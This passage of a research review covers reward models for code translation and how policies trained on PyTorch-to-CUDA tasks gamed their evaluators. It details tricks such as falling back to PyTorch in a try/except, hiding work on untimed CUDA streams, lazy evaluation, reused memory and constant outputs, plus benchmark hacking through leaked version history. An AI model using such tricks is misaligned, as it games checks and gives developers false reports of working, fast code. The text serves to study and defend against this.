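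The rule-based converter from *MultiPL-E* (2022), which BootTrans also used, then translates the function headers and tests into the 24 other languages and skips anything its rules can't handle. This step doesn't use a language model, so it avoids the errors one could introduce into the tests.

Qwen3-Coder-Next then translates each Python program into the other languages. Each translation has to continue from the converted header so that the tests can call it. NicheCodeTranslator keeps only the translations that pass every test. This leaves 184,626 verified programs, which serve as source programs in the later stages. The success rate was 91.3% for JavaScript but 15.9% for Ada.

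### Labelling ten million translations

The policies are the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. Both can answer directly or use a thinking mode, in which they first write out their reasoning. They translated the verified programs into the other languages, with five attempts per direction, and the researchers ran the translations.

The researchers labelled a translation positive if it passed every test and negative if the share of tests it passed was below a fixed threshold. They discarded the translations in between, about 705,000 of the 10.7 million. They then paired positive and negative translations to get 717,083 preference pairs.

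Requiring a positive example to pass every test is probably wise. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained a similar reward model for writing Python from descriptions. When they also treated programs that passed more than 70% of their tests as positive examples, the policy trained with the reward model averaged 37.94% on four benchmarks, compared with 38.56% when positive examples had to pass every test.

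The negative examples are more debatable. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) left out programs that passed no tests, because the cause was often a small syntax error or a missing package. NicheCodeTranslator includes them, so its reward model probably learns a good deal about what compiles.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The reward model reads the source program, the target language and a candidate translation together, and returns a single number r. (CTO's encoder processes the two programs separately.) It starts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger model than either policy, and trains on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

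loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the source program with its target language, y⁺ is the translation that passed and y⁻ is the one that failed. The formula is the DPO loss with r in place of β · log(π/π₀), and σ again gives the probability that y⁺ is the better translation:

| Score of the translation that passed | Score of the one that failed | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
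| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 1.70 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores for a source program. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 2.0 does not correspond to any particular chance of passing. GRPO can still use these scores because it compares only candidates for the same prompt.

### GRPO and the guard against answers without code

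In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy generates four translations of each source program and the reward model scores them. NicheCodeTranslator subtracts the group's average from each score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −2.0 have an average of 0.5, so the advantages are +1.5, +1.0, 0 and −2.5. If the four scores are nearly equal, the policy hardly changes.

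Graded scores help with rare languages, where all four candidates may be wrong, as long as the reward model ranks wrong translations sensibly. The model was not directly trained to do this, because each of its training pairs contrasts a translation that passed the tests with one that failed.

A refusal to translate fails every test, but a reward model may give it a middling score because its training data contains few refusals. NicheCodeTranslator therefore skips the reward model and gives the minimum reward to any answer that has no code block or is shorter than a set length. A long code block full of comments would still pass this check.

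CodeScaler has a stricter guard, which accepts only answers with a single code block that a parser can read and gives everything else a reward of 0. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, so a valid program could score lower than a rejected answer. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues convert each score z to ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. Adding this guard to an existing reward model, Skywork, improved the resulting policy by 2.0 to 4.2 points on each of four benchmarks. NicheCodeTranslator would need parsers for 25 languages to do the same, but a parser is easier to maintain than a full test environment.

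### Results on HumanEval-X++

To measure translation into rarer languages, Yuki and colleagues built HumanEval-X++. It takes the 164 problems of HumanEval-X in six source languages (C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust) and uses the MultiPL-E rules to provide headers and tests in 25 target languages. The model sees only the source code and the target header, without a description of the task. The researchers sorted the target languages into three tiers by how many people pushed code in them to GitHub in early 2026. The table gives pass@1 in per cent for the 9B model:

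| Target languages | Without thinking: before | Without thinking: after | With thinking: before | With thinking: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (9) | 75.19 | 85.57 | 70.84 | 82.31 |
| Mid-tier (7) | 51.69 | 72.24 | 54.27 | 63.57 |
| Long-tail (9) | 31.84 | 43.30 | 33.60 | 42.18 |
| All 25 | 52.42 | 66.04 | 52.31 | 62.07 |

The 4B model improved by a similar amount, from 45.08% to 58.29% without thinking and from 44.59% to 56.18% with it.

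Grouping the languages into tiers obscures which ones improved most. With thinking turned off, Ruby, Perl, Lua, Julia and D account for about 70% of the 9B model's gain. The other 20 languages improved by about five points on average. Four of the rarest languages gained little or nothing. Ada rose from 14.1% to 15.8%, OCaml from 32.0% to 35.1% and Clojure from 33.3% to 37.4%, while Racket fell from 29.5% to 27.0%. Yuki and colleagues suggest that the model lacks knowledge of these languages or doesn't follow the required output format.

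The paper also examines why translations failed. Of 22,755 translations, the 9B model got 11,886 right before training and 15,015 after, an increase of 3,129. Compile errors fell by 1,684, from 4,222 to 2,538. That drop is more than half the size of the increase in correct translations, although the totals don't show how many of the programs that newly compiled also passed their tests.

A simpler reward might have achieved part of this. In experiments on writing Python, Ouyang and colleagues found that for three of four models, static checking, which analyses code without running it, worked better as a reward than tests. Yuki and colleagues did not try a reward based only on whether the translation compiles, so it is unclear how much their reward model would improve on one.

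### What did the model learn in Ruby?

Ruby improved almost the most, yet its training labels look wrong. The table compares the share of translations that passed during labelling with the 9B model's benchmark scores without thinking, all in per cent:

| Target language | Passed during labelling | Benchmark before training | Benchmark after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 2.3 | 29.9 | 86.8 |
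| Perl | 41.2 | 9.2 | 67.8 |
| Lua | 44.8 | 26.7 | 76.4 |
| Julia | 43.5 | 40.5 | 78.9 |
| D | 15.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 |

Only 9,587 Ruby translations passed, while 383,742 became negative examples. Qwen3-Coder-Next had produced verified Ruby versions of 84.9% of the programs, so the tests can work in Ruby. The policy is also unlikely to be this bad at Ruby, since before training it scored 92.0% on translation into Python and 83.0% into PHP. Most plausibly, something about the form of its Ruby answers made working code fail.

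One candidate is the rule for where an answer ends. By default, MultiPL-E ends an answer at the first empty line in Julia, Lua and Perl. *Explain-then-Translate* (2023), an earlier study of code translation, reports that this cuts Lua translations short whenever the source program contains an extra empty line. The study removed the rule for Lua and Perl. Its note on Perl reads "same reason as Ruby", which suggests that Ruby had the same problem.

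Yuki and colleagues do not say which stopping rules they used, but their results fit this explanation. They show a failed Julia translation that sets two variables to 1 and then breaks off, without the rest of the function or its closing `end`. After training, the model writes the complete function. Across all 158 translations from C++ to Julia, compile errors fell from 99 to 35 and correct translations rose from 58 to 123. *Explain-then-Translate* also lists six languages whose original stopping rules did not stop at an empty line (Bash, Go, R, Rust, Scala and Swift). These improved by only 1 to 10 points in the NicheCodeTranslator experiment, while Julia, Lua and Perl improved by 38 to 59.

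If this is right, the model mainly learned to leave out empty lines in these languages. That would raise the benchmark score without making the translations more useful to programmers, who can ignore empty lines.

The empty-line rule can't fully explain Ruby's results, though. Perl, Lua and Julia all had pass rates above 40% during labelling, so Ruby must have had another problem at that stage, perhaps in how the software extracted the code or combined it with the tests. Many of the 383,742 negative examples may therefore be correct programs. The reward model could have learned from the few positive examples, or from other languages, which form of answer the tests accept.

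Both ideas are easy to check. Re-running the untrained model with a different stopping rule would show how much of the gain disappears, and reading a hundred of the rejected Ruby translations would show whether the labels are wrong.

### CodeScope

A second benchmark, CodeScope, is less likely to reward such habits, because it uses whole programs that read input and print output. Yuki and colleagues tested 5,317 translations between 14 languages, after removing 65 faulty tasks. The table gives the percentage that passed all tests:

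| Model | Without thinking: before | Without thinking: after | With thinking: before | With thinking: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.58 | 15.52 | 11.74 | 17.30 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.76 | 28.78 | 23.08 | 29.70 |

With thinking turned off, the 9B model gained 2.02 points on CodeScope, or about 107 translations, compared with 13.62 points on HumanEval-X++. The gains aren't directly comparable, because CodeScope's programs are harder and its 14 languages don't include Lua or Julia. The difference is still what one would expect if much of the improvement on HumanEval-X++ came from the form of the answers.

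Thinking mode gained more, 6.62 points for the 9B model, perhaps because training taught the model to reason more briefly. During training, the reasoning and answer together had to fit into 4,096 tokens. If the model was still reasoning at that limit, its answer contained no code block and received the minimum reward. Shorter reasoning would let more answers finish within the 8,192-token limit used on CodeScope. The untrained models scored lower with thinking than without it, which fits this explanation, but the paper does not report how many answers reached the limit.

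### Learned rewards compared with direct test rewards

Yuki and colleagues did not train a policy with the test results as the reward, so their experiment can't show whether the reward model is better or worse than the tests it learned from. They could have made this comparison, since they already had tests and working environments for all 25 languages. Their four training runs lasted 100 steps each, with up to 256 source programs per step and four candidates per program, for a total of at most 409,600 candidates, or 4% of the number they ran to label the data.

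The reward model therefore did not save any test runs in this experiment. It does let the researchers do all the testing before training, rerun anything that breaks, and reuse the model for later policies. It may also be faster than running tests during training. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that reward models ranked finished programs 8.6 times faster than full test suites.

Yuki and colleagues cite an earlier comparison instead of running their own. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a large coding model on about 40,000 coding and mathematics problems. For the coding problems, they compared a pass-or-fail test reward with a reward model trained on the same kind of test results. The reward model did clearly better on two internal sets of LeetCode problems. They explain that some problems had too few tests, which made the pass-or-fail reward noisy.

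A reward model could be more reliable than the tests it learned from. Suppose that one problem's tests contain only sorted arrays, so that returning `A[0]` passes, while the tests for a hundred similar problems contain unsorted arrays. The reward model is trained on far more cases in which returning the first element fails, so it may give `A[0]` a low score even where it passes the tests. This corrects occasional mistakes in the tests but not mistakes that most of the suites share, such as the apparent problem with Ruby.

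Practice had changed by 2025, when *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* observed that recent work, including DeepSeek's, no longer used learned reward models where reliable tests existed. The CodeScaler experiments have since reopened the question. They trained two models with GRPO on about 24,000 programming problems with carefully checked tests, using one type of reward at a time. The figures are average accuracy on four benchmarks, in per cent:

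| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Tests, pass or fail | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Skywork (general reward model) | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM (from *ACECODER*) | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

One reward model outperformed the test reward and two did worse. CodeScaler has the advantage of learning from programs that the 8B model wrote while training with the test reward on these same problems. Copying the method requires doing that test-based training first.

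The source of the labels also mattered. The researchers trained another version of CodeScaler on programs and test results from KodCode, whose tests are synthetic. A policy trained with this version scored 11.58% on Codeforces problems, compared with 15.95% for one trained with the original. NicheCodeTranslator also takes its problems from KodCode but generates its own tests.

Combining test results with a reward model's score may work better than using either alone. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained an AI agent to fix bugs in real software projects. The agent solved 51.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with tests alone as the reward, and 54.8% with a reward model's score added. With the reward model alone, it learned faster at first but ended up solving fewer tasks than with the combination. For NicheCodeTranslator, this would mean using both signals in languages with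 reliable test environments and only the reward model for the rest.

### Over-optimisation of the reward model

A reward model scores some wrong translations too high, and a policy trained on its scores with reinforcement learning tends to produce them. If training keeps reinforcing these translations, the scores may keep rising while the translations get worse. This is called over-optimisation, a form of gaming that requires no intent from the policy.

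An experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows the pattern. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, and the reward was either the result of real tests or a prediction by another language model, the judge, of whether the program would pass them. They scored the trained model by running real tests on 90 separate problems. The average score was 0.49 before training and peaked at 0.90 with real tests as the reward. It peaked at 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at only 0.70 and then fell to 0.65, while the scores given by that judge kept rising. They did only one training run with each judge, and they caution that one can't tell from the curves what the policy was exploiting.

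Standard checks on a reward model can miss this danger. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts. Training improved steadily with one but collapsed with the other. The model that caused the collapse was worse at separating successful from failed attempts overall, and its scores poorly reflected the actual chance of success.

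NicheCodeTranslator's higher benchmark scores show that over-optimisation did not cancel out its gains within 100 steps. Over-optimisation could still have begun in some languages. Racket's lower score may be a sign of it, or may be due to chance, as Yuki and colleagues trained each policy only once and report no statistical measures. Longer training would be riskier, because the reward model learned only from translations by the untrained policies, and the policy moves further from these with every step.

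They could use their existing tests to check for the problem. Every ten steps or so, they could test a few hundred new translations in each language and compare the pass rate with the average reward. If the reward kept rising in a language while its pass rate stalled or fell, they could stop training there, or label the new translations and retrain the reward model on them.

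## PyTorch-to-CUDA translation: programs that gamed the reward

A policy can game a reward that comes from running its programs, just as it can exploit a learned reward model. Developers have documented this in detail for translation from PyTorch to CUDA. PyTorch is a Python library for neural networks, with ready-made operations such as matrix multiplication. The translation replaces these operations with CUDA code written for one particular case, in the form of kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU).

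The source program still defines the correct output. But because the PyTorch program already works, a translation is useful only if it runs faster, so the reward depends on speed as well as on matching outputs. All three systems described here use KernelBench, a collection of 250 PyTorch programs: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (Level 3). Its evaluator runs the PyTorch program and the translation on the same random inputs, compares their outputs, allowing for small rounding differences, and times both.

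*Kevin-32B* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO at Stanford University and the AI company Cognition. A translation whose outputs matched PyTorch's earned 0.3 plus its speedup, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the translation's. Any other translation earned zero. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also used GRPO, but a correct translation earned only its speedup.

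The third system involves no training. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a search built at the Japanese company Sakana AI. Existing language models propose four kernels at a time, and an evaluator checks whether they are correct and times them. The next prompt includes up to five kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, so a kernel that fools the evaluator can become an example for later proposals.

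### Calling the original program

Baronio and colleagues first tried smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, and these often returned PyTorch's own answer. Some translations copied the PyTorch program, and others inherited its code. A third kind contained faulty CUDA code with PyTorch as a fallback, as in this simplified example for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

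```python
def forward(x):
    try:
        return my_cuda_relu(x)
    except Exception:
        return torch.nn.functional.relu(x)
```

If the CUDA code fails to compile, the function returns PyTorch's correct result. Checking outputs cannot detect this, whatever the test inputs, because the output is correct for every input.

A copy runs at PyTorch's speed, so it receives a reward of 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. A genuine first attempt is often slower than PyTorch and receives less. In one example from *Kevin-32B*, the model's first LayerNorm kernel was correct but ran at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed, for a reward of 0.9. Its second ran 4.27 times as fast as PyTorch, for a reward of 4.57. A fast genuine kernel therefore receives a higher reward than a copy, but a weak model may never write one.

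GRPO then strongly reinforces the copy. If one of 16 candidates is a copy and the other 15 fail, the copy gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. Baronio and colleagues say this is why gaming appears when the tasks are too hard for the model. They switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which still gamed the reward, but less crudely. On Level 2 tasks, it wrote CUDA code for steps that take little compute, such as ReLU, and left the compute-heavy convolution in PyTorch.

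Their longer paper, *Kevin* (2025), lists the rules they added. A response earns zero if it contains `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`, which hold many of PyTorch's operations, or the words `try`, `except` or `pass`. The paper shows examples of gamed kernels but doesn't count them. On 100 new tasks, with 16 runs of eight attempts each, the trained model found a correct kernel for 82% and had an average speedup of 1.10, compared with 56% and 0.53 for the untrained QwQ-32B. Copying PyTorch every time would have scored 100% and 1.0, so without the ban, a model that had learned nothing about CUDA could have looked almost as good as the trained one.

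A ban on particular words is easy to get round. PyTorch's `x.clamp(min=0)`, for example, also computes ReLU but contains none of the forbidden terms. Baronio and colleagues also require the response to contain a CUDA kernel, but *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes models that write a kernel and never call it. A profiler would give better evidence than a text search because it records what runs on the GPU.

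### Errors in timing and memory

CUDA-L1's most common trick exploited the timer. A GPU receives its work through queues called streams, and work on separate streams can run at the same time. KernelBench recorded the start and end times on the main stream only, so the trained model learned to create extra streams and run the computation on them. If the main stream finishes after 0.5 milliseconds while the real work takes 10 milliseconds on another stream, the timer shows 0.5. The evaluator waits for all the work before comparing outputs, so the answer is still correct.

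Li and colleagues found that 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) gamed the reward by running work on CUDA streams that the timer did not wait for. This produced an entirely artificial overall speedup of 18×. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent it, so the team changed the evaluator to wait for every stream before stopping the clock. After this and other changes, CUDA-L1's average speedup was 3.12× and its median was 1.42×.

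Users on GitHub found another problem, which Li and colleagues call lazy evaluation. The program returns an object that stores the inputs and does the calculation only when the correctness check reads the result, after the timer has stopped. The evaluator now accepts only an ordinary PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers) that already occupies memory. Other programs reduced the amount of computation by lowering settings such as the batch size (the number of examples to process at once). The prompt now forbids this. Li and colleagues give no counts for either problem.

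Memory reuse caused a different kind of error. KernelBench ran the PyTorch program first, and the translation could then receive the same block of memory for its output. The block still held the correct answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the output, or none of it, could pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the translation first.

The AI CUDA Engineer also found what its developers call a memory exploit, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check and may be the same weakness. Sakana AI's own tests missed it, and a Twitter user discovered it by trying the published kernels. It affected "a small percentage of cases" according to the revised report, and "a number of cases" according to a company statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a trade press article. Neither gives a figure. Lange and colleagues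 then made the evaluator more robust.

### Too few inputs and too little variation

Some CUDA-L1 programs stored their results under the memory address of the input. When a new input arrived at the same address, they returned the old output. This should fail whenever the inputs differ, but a few such programs passed because the old output was within the allowed error of the correct one.

The tasks made the reward easier to game. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, so with thousands of numbers each share is tiny. If the evaluator allows an error of 0.01 and every correct value is below that, a program that returns only zeros passes.

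Sakana AI's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), checked the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 for such weaknesses and flagged almost 90. Excluding these tasks reduced the average speedup of a newer version of the search from 3.13× to 1.49×. Sakana AI now presents this paper on its project page in place of the original claims.

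Only part of that drop is gaming. For most of the flagged tasks, the only fault was that a language model had judged the PyTorch program inefficient. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero except on its diagonal, by another matrix. The PyTorch program performs a full matrix multiplication, although multiplying each row of the other matrix by a single number gives the same result. Li and colleagues present their 64-fold speedup on this task as a success, while the follow-up paper lists a 51-fold speedup on it as an example of an exploit. The translation is correct and the speedup is real, but it is large mainly because the PyTorch program was so slow.

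One Level 2 task averages the outputs of a convolution into one number per position and then applies softmax to each number separately. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the final output is a constant. One generated kernel wrote that constant and was 123 times as fast as PyTorch. By the definition of functional equivalence, this is a correct translation, and an optimising compiler might do the same. The task is flawed because it can't show whether a model can write a fast convolution.

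### Which of these could happen in other translation tasks?

The table groups the behaviours by the gap that made them possible. The last column shows whether each would also pay if the reward depended only on correct outputs:

| Behaviour | System | Gap in the evaluation | Pays without a speed reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying PyTorch or falling back to it | Kevin-32B | Access to the original program | Yes |
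| Translating only the cheap steps | Kevin-32B | Access to the original program | Yes |
| Leaving the computation to other streams | CUDA-L1 | Flawed measurement | No |
| Delaying the computation | CUDA-L1 | Flawed measurement | No |
| Reducing the batch size | CUDA-L1 | Flawed measurement | No |
| Avoiding the correctness check through memory | AI CUDA Engineer | Flawed measurement | Yes |
| Returning stored results | CUDA-L1 | Too little variation in inputs or outputs | No |
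| Writing a constant | AI CUDA Engineer (follow-up) | Too little variation in inputs or outputs | Yes |

Copying works well here because the source and the translation are both Python files that can use PyTorch. A plain copy would fail between two different languages, but a translation could still run the original code if the evaluator leaves it accessible. For example, a Python translation of a Java program could start the original and return its output, and a Rust translation could call the C function it is meant to replace. CoTran's length guard would catch such a program only if its length fell outside the guard's limits.

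Leftover memory is less of a risk when the source and the translation run as separate processes, as they usually do when the languages differ. Files can still leak the answers, for example if a translation can read the expected outputs from the test folder. Programs that print a constant answer, such as the Lua programs that printed "0", need no special access.

Gaming also occurs in programming tasks outside translation. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, tested three coding agents. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code showed explicit reward hacking, and Google's Gemini CLI also showed misaligned behaviour. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, jumped by 20% to about 64%. They became suspicious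 because no other benchmark showed a similar jump. The score had risen because the task files still included the project's version history, which can contain the finished solution.

### Defending the evaluator

Even a well-written test that compares outputs can only detect wrong outputs, so it misses the many gamed kernels that returned correct ones. Better inputs help catch the gamed kernels that returned wrong outputs. Li and colleagues check each program on 1,000 random inputs because they found the five used in earlier work insufficient.

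The inputs also need to vary. KernelBench originally drew them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which almost never gives a value above 5. A kernel that replaced every larger value with 10 would therefore pass. The new version can draw from several other distributions, including a lognormal one with about 5% of values above 5. Its developers also repaired tasks whose outputs barely changed, including those with the pointless softmax.

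Sakana AI's follow-up paper introduces robust-kbench, a benchmark that varies input sizes and the network's starting values. Tests with it showed that some kernels were fast only on the input sizes used during the search. The kernels for LayerNorm and a simple network layer lost speed on new sizes, while one for a larger block of the ResNet image model stayed fast.

Isolation prevents a translation from accessing the original program. It is safest to run the translation in its own process, without the source program, the expected outputs or the timing code. Baronio and colleagues put their evaluator in a sandbox, but mainly so that a crashing kernel would not stop the training. Isolation is harder for PyTorch than for most source languages because a translation needs PyTorch to receive its inputs and return its outputs, so they also needed a ban.

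Physical limits can expose some false timings. The Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, which takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 GPU can perform at most about 990 trillion per second, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, and any shorter time must be wrong. This check misses programs that cheat but report a plausible time.

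CUDA-L1 also repeats suspicious measurements. If a speedup exceeds 3, or is more than twice the previous record, the program is timed again on a second GPU of the same type, and the two results must agree within 10%. This removes random timing errors, but a program that exploits a flaw in the timing method would show the same false speedup on the second GPU.

A language model can also inspect the code. When the reward jumps, CUDA-L1 sends the program to a checking model, along with the three most similar cases from a database of known tricks. Li and colleagues don't report how often this model is right. The follow-up paper tested language models on the related task of finding ordinary errors in kernels. The models were right 82% of the time for compile errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for incorrect numerical results, each on a balanced set of 30 kernels, where random guessing would score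 50%. A policy could also learn to fool the checker, just as it can over-optimise a reward model.

Li and colleagues also clip unusually high rewards so that one suspicious result can't dominate training. Their description suggests that they clip before applying GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. If so, clipping does not help when one gamed program in a group of 16 succeeds and all the others fail, because the division restores its full advantage of +3.87.

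*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana AI's published collection of about 30,000 kernels for comparison, but screened the kernels for gaming first. For each of 59 tasks, a detector reviewed the code of the fastest kernel marked as correct. If the detector classified it as gaming or as plain PyTorch, the next fastest was reviewed, until one passed or none remained. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result depends on how well the detector recognises tricks.

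*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of attempts by three leading models to improve GPU kernels and other algorithms, and evaluates the resulting code on tasks hidden from the agents. If the visible score rises while the hidden one stalls or falls, the agent has probably exploited the evaluation. This comparison can reveal exploits that nobody knew about in advance. However, a flaw in the timer would inflate both scores, so the hidden tasks also need a separate way of measuring speed. The Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits appear even after developers fix the known ones, and recommends that people read any program with a very high score.

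## Independent checks of tests, references and reward models

An evaluator can be wrong even when no model is exploiting it. A test suite may lack an input that exposes a fault, a dataset may contain a broken reference translation, and a reward model may score a program incorrectly. Several studies have measured how often these errors occur, mostly by rechecking finished programs with better inputs.

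### Ten tests, a hundred tests and boundary cases

Suppose a wrong translation differs from its source program on 5% of inputs. Ten independent random tests, about as many as TransCoder-Test has per task, have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of all missing the fault. With a hundred tests, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

The harm to training depends on how many such programs the policy writes. If it writes as many translations with this fault as correct ones, about 37% of the translations that earn the full reward are wrong when there are ten tests, and 0.6% when there are a hundred.

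Random tests do much worse on faults that only a few special inputs trigger. If a function takes one integer with a million equally likely values, and its translation is wrong only at 1, a hundred random tests miss the fault 99.99% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability takes about three million random tests. A programmer who habitually tries 0, 1 and the largest value would catch it with those three tests.

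Rounding is a realistic example. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (Rabbi, Saha and Yang, 2026) points out that `round(2.5)` gives 2 in Python, while C, C++ and Java typically round away from zero and give 3. A translation that swaps one rounding function for the other is wrong only for numbers exactly halfway between two integers, so a randomly chosen decimal will almost never reveal the error.

### Eleven C-to-Rust systems, tested again

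Fuzzing and differential testing make it practical to try many more inputs than a fixed test suite contains. Fuzzing generates varied inputs automatically. Differential testing runs two programs, here the source and its translation, on the same inputs and flags any difference in their outputs.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C to Rust. Only one of the 34 papers reported trying its correctness check on translations known to be wrong. Eleven of the systems had runnable public releases of both the C programs and their Rust translations. Hassnain ran each pair on generated inputs, compared every output, and counted a difference only where the C standard defines the C program's behaviour.

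All eleven systems had released defective translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, 93 of which caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 translations. For 81 of those, the released check never compared the source program and its translation on an input that exposes the fault.

Syzygy reported that its translation of a compression program passed a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters. On an empty input, however, the C program writes a short final block and the Rust version writes nothing. More tests in the same length range would not have found this difference, because none of them would have used an empty input.

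VERT, another of the systems, checks translations with a fuzzer and, where possible, a model checker, which examines every input within set limits. Hassnain tested 305 of its functions and found 48 defective, though VERT had recorded all 48 as passing the fuzzer. In the released version, the fuzzing command only replays saved inputs, and just 2 of 506 benchmarks include any. The model checker never reaches the line that compares the results. One of the 48 defective functions computes n² instead of n(2n − 1). The model checker would have missed this fault even with a working comparison, because its settings allowed only n = 0 and n = 1, where the two formulas agree.

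In three other cases, the check ran an input that could expose the error but covered only part of the result. RustMap passed its compressed output through a recovery tool before checking it, and SACTOR read only a test program's exit code, which indicated success even though the program had printed a failure.

Checks worked when they compared outputs fully on the right inputs. The test inputs that ACTOR recorded exposed defects only in translations it had already rejected. This supports using tests as a reward, provided the inputs are well chosen.

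The true number of defects is probably higher, because Hassnain's inputs also miss faults. When Hassnain planted small bugs in working translations, the inputs caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. But some of the 160 defects may matter little. About half of those in ACTOR's translations come from reading numbers differently from C. For example, C accepts " 12" with a leading space, but Rust's standard parser rejects it.

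### From the supplied tests to new ones

As Hassnain notes, EvalPlus showed in 2023 that weak tests overstate the correctness of code written by language models. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) provides a recent before-and-after comparison for translation. Its system, Reboot, used AI agents to translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. The agents worked on each translation until it passed all the supplied tests. The researchers then wrote tests the agents had never seen and took the expected outputs from the C programs.

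| Interpreter | Lines of C code run by the supplied tests | Supplied tests passed | New tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 88% | 100% | 91.8% |
| awk | 74% | 100% | 78.8% |
| gnu-bc | 85% | 100% | 78.6% |
| mujs | 88% | 100% | 74.8% |
| picoc | 81% | 100% | 69.5% |
| pocketpy | 81% | 100% | 61.6% |

A pass-or-fail reward based on the supplied tests would have given all six translations the maximum score. Line coverage was a poor predictor of what the tests had missed. The test suites for wren and mujs both ran 88% of the C code, but the mujs translation failed the new tests at three times the rate of the wren translation.

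The size of the drop depends on the new tests. On the official JavaScript conformance suite, the translation of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, passed 83.9% of the 9,853 tests that the C version passes. These interpreters have between 6,000 and 23,000 lines of code, so they have far more room for hidden faults than the short functions in TransCoder-Test.

Even a small program's translation can pass its tests and still be faulty. *Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed translations of scientific programs from CUDA to OpenMP, a vendor-neutral way to write parallel code. One program simulates neurons, which cannot fire again for a short time after each spike. The translation left out the line that counts this time down. Its output still matched the original's on the developers' three inputs, the largest of which simulates 500,000 neurons. The error appears only for certain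 starting states, and fuzzing exposed it with 1,280 neurons and a single time step.

The same experiments show that translations can compile without being correct. The compilation rate reached 100% for this program and 94% for another, but none of the translations of either was correct.

### Generated and converted tests

*ReCodeAgent* (2026), a system that translates whole software projects, used an AI agent to write 3,642 tests for code that the developers' tests had missed. Coverage rose from 70.8% to 85.4%. Only 13 of the new tests failed, which may mean that the translations were good or that the tests were easy to pass. The coverage figures don't show which, because they measure how much code the tests run, not how many faults they would detect.

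Mutation testing, which measures fault detection directly, gives less comfortable results. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, planted small faults in 50 C++ projects. The projects' own human-written tests caught 55.9% of them on average. Three AI coding agents then translated the tests to Rust, and the researchers repeated the measurement on Rust versions of the projects:

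| Measure | C++ tests | Rust tests, range over three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults caught | 55.9% | 48.9–51.4% |
| Lines of code run | 74.7% | 61.2–65.1% |
| Edge cases covered | 34.0% | 28.7–29.7% |

Some projects had larger losses than the averages suggest. In 55% of projects, the translated tests caught fewer faults than the originals, and in the worst case the share of faults caught fell by nearly 70%. Some of the difference may arise because the faults planted in C++ and Rust are not identical. BootTrans and NicheCodeTranslator use rule-based conversion, which avoids the agents' mistakes.

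A generated test can also contain the wrong expected output. In *DSTC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a dataset for writing code from descriptions, which StarCoder2-15B-Instruct had created with the help of its own tests. A much larger model judged only 48% of the answers correct. The larger model can also make mistakes, but the figure suggests that a model's own tests are a weak filter for its programs.

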